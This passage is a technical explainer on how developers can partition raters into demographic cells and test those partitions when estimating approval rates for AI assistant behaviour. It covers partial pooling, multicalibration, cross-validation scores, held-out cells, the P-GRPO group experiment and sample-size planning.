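The methods offer a small group different things.

| Method | What a small group gets | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling | An estimate at any sample size, with low error on average over cells but possibly a large bias for an unusual one | Cells vary around the model's predictions in a common pattern |
| Multicalibration | Correct averages at each predicted level, if the group is in the collection and large enough | Recorded data identify the group, and the sample represents it |
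| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Influence in proportion to its share of raters, with no separate check | The raters of each pair are a random sample of the population |

Multicalibration's guarantee doesn't depend on how the true values vary between groups, so it covers a large group even if that group is very unusual. But a small group gets little help from other people's answers. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) describes the related theory of multi-group learning, in which each group's error bound shrinks as that group's own sample grows.

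Suppose 14 of the 20 people in a cell approve and a main-effects model predicts 50 percent. With a small tolerance, the correction would move the prediction to about 70 percent, the noisy direct estimate. If the developer ignores gaps below two standard errors, or about 22 points, the prediction stays at 50 percent. Partial pooling moves it part of the way, to about 52 percent in the earlier MRP example. For cells this small, partial pooling is the better tool unless the developer has reason to expect the cell to be unusual. However, strong pooling can increase bias. In *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021), the methods that shrank most had the least variable but most biased estimates for groups as small as 1.3 percent of the population.

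A developer can combine the two approaches by fitting a partially pooled model and then correcting it only on groups with several hundred respondents, where a persistent gap probably means that the model lacks an interaction. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) describes a similar compromise for survey weighting. Its weights match the population closely on single attributes and more loosely on combinations, which the paper shows is equivalent to a multilevel model of who responds.

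### Whose errors get checked

With overlapping groups, the developer doesn't have to choose one partition but still has to choose the collection of groups. No method can include every possible group, because any imperfect model fails the group made up of the people it gets wrong. The developer must therefore decide which attributes to record, which combinations to form and how small a group may be. With 1,200 respondents and a minimum of 20 people per group, a religious community that makes up half a percent of the sample has about six members and is excluded. If nobody asked respondents about their religion, the community can't be included at any sample size.

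Developers who don't use group labels still have to decide how small a group to represent. Pairwise calibration averages over all raters, so a set of reward functions that left out the preferences of 5 percent of them would misstate the share of raters who prefer a given response by at most 5 percentage points on any pair, which adds no more than 0.0025 to the squared error. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outlier functions that disagree too often with the population. Such a function may reflect one person's extreme views or those of a coherent minority, which also disagrees with the population often, and without labels the developer can't tell which.

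Accurately predicting every listed group's answers doesn't show whether those answers should guide behavior. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method doesn't address unfair data. If the raters from a community are its most permissive members, a multicalibrated model will reproduce their permissiveness.

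## Testing whether a finer partition is justified

A developer can always divide the data further, and the new cells will differ a little by chance. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a finer partition is justified only if the cells really differ and the estimates are precise enough to show it. A developer can check this with methods ranging from simple counts to predictions for groups left out of the fitting data.

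### Counting people

The quickest check is to list the number of people in every cell, including the empty ones, because an average doesn't show which cells are too small. If 1,200 people fall at random into 60 equally common cells, the average is 20, but the smallest cell will typically have only 10 or 11. Uneven survey weights reduce the effective sample size further. If the weights in a cell of 20 people have a standard deviation of half their mean, its effective sample size is about 16.

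Cell size also affects a model's measured error. Suppose true approval is 50 percent and a model predicts exactly that. Its prediction will still miss the observed share by an average of 8.8 points in a cell of 20 people, compared with 2.3 points in a cell of 300. A developer who switches from four age bands to sixty cells will therefore see the measured error rise even if the model is perfect. Wu and Bodhwani advise against reporting a model's distance from a cell without the number of respondents in that cell.

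The counts show nothing about whether the cells differ. Four age bands of 300 people may all hold the same opinion.

### Measuring the differences between cells

The next check is the between-cell variance, which needs an interval as well as an estimate. In the running example, the estimate of τ is 8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 12.5 points if the errors are normally distributed. A standard test for any difference between the cells would miss a true τ of 8 in about a quarter of surveys this size, so a nonsignificant result is a poor reason to merge cells.

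A large τ doesn't show which attribute is responsible. Setting might account for most of it and region for none, so the residual-variance check described earlier is useful for each added attribute. A large τ also doesn't show that opinions differ, since Wu and Bodhwani warn that translation or the way a survey was conducted can produce differences between countries.

Comparing sixty cells in pairs takes 1,770 comparisons, and about 88 of them would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no cells truly differed. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don’t have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling, which moves the estimates toward each other, whereas the classical correction leaves them in place and widens the intervals. In the running example, with τ at 8 points, uncorrected comparisons would flag about 196 pairs and partially pooled comparisons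 about 11.

### Comparing coarse and fine estimates

The developer can then fit one model with a coarse partition and another with a fine one to the same questions, and compare their estimates for the same people. For instance, Gao and colleagues divided the ages of respondents to a 2008 American phone survey into 12, 48 or 72 categories. Crossing a fine age scale with five other attributes gave about 2.6 million possible cells, but their census data contained people in only 929,082 of them.

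An average of the fine estimates, weighted by population share, should roughly match the direct estimate for any large, representative group. If it doesn't, either the weights are wrong or the finer cells are correcting for nonresponse, and the developer needs to find out which. It also helps to count how many decisions the finer partition changes. If it moves most estimates by a percentage point and no cell crosses the 60 percent threshold, there is little practical reason to use it.

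This comparison shows whether the choice of partition matters, but to learn which partition is more accurate, the developer has to score both models against answers that neither was fitted to.

### Why error on individual answers can mislead

The usual score is the average squared error on held-out individual answers. This suits predicting individual answers, but it can rank models wrongly when the aim is to estimate an average, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, give an example with two people whose true values are both 0. Predicting 0 and 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and an average of 0.5. Predicting −2 and 2 gives a mean squared error of 4 but the correct average of 0.

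The same thing can happen when a developer chooses how to split a cell. In an earlier example, graduates were 30 percent of a cell's population but 70 percent of its raters. The blunt answer was approved by 65 percent of graduates and 45 percent of the others. Suppose men and women each make up half of both the raters and the population, and 69 percent of the male raters and 49 percent of the female raters approve. The developer can split the cell by only one attribute.

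| Split by | Reduction in squared error on raters' answers | Estimated approval (true value 51%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 59% |
| Sex | 0.0100 | 59% |
| Education | 0.0084 | 51% |

A developer who looked only at individual error would split by sex and keep the 8-point error. Weighting the held-out answers to match the population would make education score better than sex in this example, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

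Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) tested both versions of the score in a study of cross-validation for MRP. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people, sampled 1,000 people from each, and fitted 15 models with different combinations of four attributes. One attribute, like education above, strongly affected both participation and the answer, while another, like sex, strongly affected only the answer.

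The unweighted score had a correlation of 0.98 in absolute value with the accuracy of individual predictions, but only 0.53 with the accuracy of the population estimate. Weighting raised the second correlation to 0.69. Both versions identified the best and worst models, but the unweighted score ranked models with only the sex-like attribute slightly above models with only the education-like one, even though the education-like models were almost as accurate as the full model. For estimates of single groups, the best model varied by group, and the weighted score hardly distinguished between the models.

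Random noise can also make models hard to compare. Gelman and Wei Wang tried to compare regressions of poll data by their predictive accuracy, as Gelman recounts in *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance to choose among models* (2015). The discussion under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a March post on Gelman's blog, returns to their finding that random fluctuations can hide the differences between multilevel models, partly because yes-or-no answers are so noisy.

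In the running example with 20 people per cell, adding interactions to a model with only main effects reduces the expected squared error on individual answers by about 0.0001, out of a total near 0.25. The standard error of that reduction is about 0.0003, larger than the reduction itself. With 200 people per cell, the reduction is 0.0006 and its standard error is 0.0002, so the developer would usually detect it. A tie on this score in a small survey is therefore not evidence that the coarse model is good enough.

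A better score depends on what the estimates are for. If w is a cell's population share, the squared error for the cells and for the population are

$$\sum_c w_c(\hat\theta_c-\theta_c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\sum_c w_c(\hat\theta_c-\theta_c)\Big)^2$$

Kennedy and colleagues use the second expression for population estimates. Since the true shares are unknown, they substitute each cell's observed share and predict it from a model fitted without that cell. They leave the cell out because a model that copied the observed shares would otherwise get a perfect score. In their simulations, this method ranked the models correctly but made their errors look much smaller than they were. It therefore helps a developer choose between partitions, but not decide whether the chosen one is accurate enough.

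The method needs at least one person in every cell, so Kennedy and colleagues fill empty cells with predictions from a fuller reference model. When they deliberately chose a reference model that omitted the attribute linked to participation, the ranking was wrong.

A developer who wants different behavior in different cells should use the first expression, because the second lets errors in different groups cancel out. Substituting observed shares adds about the same sampling variance to every model's score, so the expected ranking stays the same.

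### Predicting unseen combinations

A model can be right for each attribute separately and wrong for their combinations, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing it on combinations it has not seen. They distinguish this from holding out questions, whole groups or later periods. The developer removes one cell, such as people aged 18 to 24 in the north judging an answer at work, and predicts its approval rate from the other cells, as Kim did with the Korean survey.

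A single held-out cell is a weak test of a prediction. In the running example, sampling error would typically make even a perfect prediction miss a 20-person cell's observed share by 11 points, and a prediction from main effects would miss it by about 12. Averaging the squared gap between predicted and observed shares over all sixty cells makes the test more useful. The expected average is about 149 when predicting from main effects and 189 when predicting the overall share for every cell, although each figure would vary by roughly 30 from one survey to the next.

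This test can't justify a term that applies to only one cell. If young northerners have an unusual norm at work, removing their answers also removes the only evidence of it, so the fine model will do no better than the coarse one. To test for such exceptions, the developer should hold out some of the people in each cell, along with all of their ratings, and fit the models to the rest. Homan and colleagues' predictive scores instead hold out one rating at a time.

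Overlap between datasets can also make a test too easy. Two benchmarks with different names may draw on the same surveys, so Wu and Bodhwani advise checking where each benchmark's data comes from.

### Questions on which groups agree

A fine partition can lead a model to exaggerate differences between groups. The models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, for example, overstated how far women's offensiveness ratings differ from the average. Testing a model on questions where the groups agree reveals this error, because any sizable difference it predicts between them must be false.

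Such questions are hard to find. Two groups of 20 people can give the same result by chance, since the difference between them has a standard error of 15.8 points. Reducing that error to 3 points requires about 556 people in each group. The developer should also choose the questions with one part of the data and measure the differences with another. Otherwise, the selection will favor questions on which the groups looked alike only by chance.

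A model that ignores groups entirely passes this test, so the developer also needs questions on which groups clearly differ. On those questions, the spread of the model's predictions across cells should match the estimated τ. The spread of the survey estimates is not a good substitute for τ, because direct estimates vary too much across cells and partially pooled ones vary too little. With a true τ of 8 points and 20 people per cell, direct estimates have a standard deviation of 13.7 points and partially pooled ones 4.7. A model trained to match the direct estimates would learn differences about 70 percent too large.

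### An experiment with 1 to 50 groups

The most direct experiment on the number of groups in preference training comes from researchers at Apple. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modified a common training method called GRPO. In GRPO, a language model produces several answers to the same request, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The modified version, P-GRPO, compares each reward R with past rewards for the same group of users:

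$$A = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p+\epsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards in group p, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partition therefore determines which users share a baseline, but all groups still train the same language model.

The data came from MovieLens, which contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The language model received a person's age, sex, occupation and recent films and picked the next film from four candidates. Wang and colleagues formed the groups by clustering people on age, sex and occupation, so the groups resemble demographic cells. Disparity is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.

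| Number of groups | Accuracy | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| 5 | 75.2% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| 15 | 75.2% | 10.2 |
| 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| 25 | 76.1% | 9.4 |
| 30 | 74.7% | 16.9 |
| 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from going from one group to five. Accuracy then stayed within a point up to 25 groups and fell slightly beyond that. Disparity was lowest at 20 groups and rose sharply from 30 onward. A separate analysis of the clusters had also suggested 20 groups.

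Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to "sample starvation", meaning that small groups provide too few rewards for a stable baseline. This is plausible but untested. Fifty groups would still average about 120 people each, although some may be much smaller. A good test would be to partially pool the baselines by moving each group's mean and standard deviation toward the overall values. If this reduced disparity at 50 groups, sparse data would be the likely cause.

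The way disparity was measured may explain part of the rise. The paper doesn't specify which groups it used to calculate disparity, and the disparity reported for the one-group model must come from another partition, since a single group has no gap. If the other rows use the training groups, disparity would tend to grow with the number of groups even if the model served everyone equally well. For example, with 2,000 test questions divided evenly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of 10 groups, and about 31 points with 50 groups.

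Differences between training runs may matter too. The paper treats a single group and completely random group labels as equivalent methods, yet disparity was 10.1 points in one case and 18.4 in the other. The increase from 25 to 30 groups is no larger than that 8.3-point gap, though the increase at 50 groups is harder to attribute to differences between runs.

Randomizing the labels gives good evidence that the groups have to be meaningful. When Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, accuracy with ten groups fell only from 75.7 to 75.2 percent. When all the labels were random, it fell to 72.0 percent, about the same as ordinary GRPO.

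Film choices are weak evidence about judgments of appropriateness. The next film a person watched is a recorded fact about that person, but the running example estimates how many people in a cell approve. Accuracy on film choices is also an individual-level score, with the limitations described above. The data include no settings, and a bad film suggestion does no harm. The experiment supports testing several numbers of groups, but it gives no reason to expect 20 or 25 to suit judgments of an assistant's behavior.

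### How many people to ask

If existing data can't settle whether cells differ, the developer has to collect more. For approval rates near 50 percent, a direct estimate with a typical error of e points needs 2,500 / e² people. With partial pooling, the number is

$$n = 2{,}500\left(\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\right)$$

| Typical error | People per cell, direct estimate | Partial pooling, τ = 8 | Total for 60 cells with pooling |
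|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 61 | 3,660 |
| 3 points | 278 | 239 | 14,340 |
| 2 points | 625 | 586 | 35,160 |

Pooling reduces the number of people needed per cell by 39 at every level of precision, which is a large share of the sample for a rough estimate but a very small share for a precise one. This reduction is an average over cells, so for a group that the developer expects to be unusual, it is safer to use the sample sizes for direct estimates.

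A developer who only needs to know whether a cell's approval exceeds 60 percent may need far fewer people or far more, depending on how close the cell's true approval is to 60 percent. If the developer accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a cell at the threshold and wants an 80 percent chance of correctly passing one above it, a cell with 75 percent approval needs about 61 people and one with 65 percent needs about 580. A small first survey can show which cells are close to the threshold and need more respondents.

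The developer can *oversample* small groups, which means recruiting them at a higher rate than their share of the population. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the population and the developer can ask 1,200 people.

| Minority and majority respondents | Typical error, minority | Majority | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 1,080 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 and 900 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
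| 600 and 600 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Raising the minority's sample size from 120 to 300 reduces the error in the minority's estimate by more than a third and barely affects the population estimate. The developer must still weight the answers by population share when estimating for the whole population. A reward model trained on the unweighted answers would give the minority 25 percent of the influence instead of 10 percent.

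### Deciding whose judgments to collect

Developers increasingly let language models label most comparisons and ask people about only a few. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to divide a limited number of human labels between people. They measure how well the training data represent person i by a utility U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Each human label reduces the error on its comparison to zero. The method repeatedly chooses the comparison with the largest gain in welfare, which is approximately

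$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here s is the expected error of the language model's label for comparison j, M is the number of comparisons per person, and ε is a constant set to 0.5. The weight w lets the developer favor a chosen group. When ρ is below 1, people whose preferences the data represent poorly get priority. With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.77 as for someone with a utility of 0.87.

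Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, with human labels for 20 percent of the comparisons. In one of the four main datasets, average utility was 90.4 percent, compared with 85.5 percent when they chose comparisons at random. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with ρ at 1, raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points across the datasets. The group received over a third of the labels, and accuracy fell somewhat both on average and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of those losses but reduced the favored group's gain.

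These priorities mattered much less after training. When Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities in two datasets, each measure of utility for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons had a larger effect than choosing whom to favor, and language models trained on the chosen labels achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that a complete set of true labels would have brought.

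The method also depends on estimating where the language model is wrong. Since true labels are unavailable in advance, Ding and colleagues compare its predictions with the average prediction of three other language models. If all four confidently make the same mistake about a small community, the estimated error is close to zero and the method may never collect labels from its members. For example, if every model predicts 95 percent approval where the true rate is 20 percent, the estimated squared error is 0.05 and the actual one is 0.72. Reserving some of the human labels for randomly chosen people in every cell would give the developer a chance to discover such mistakes.
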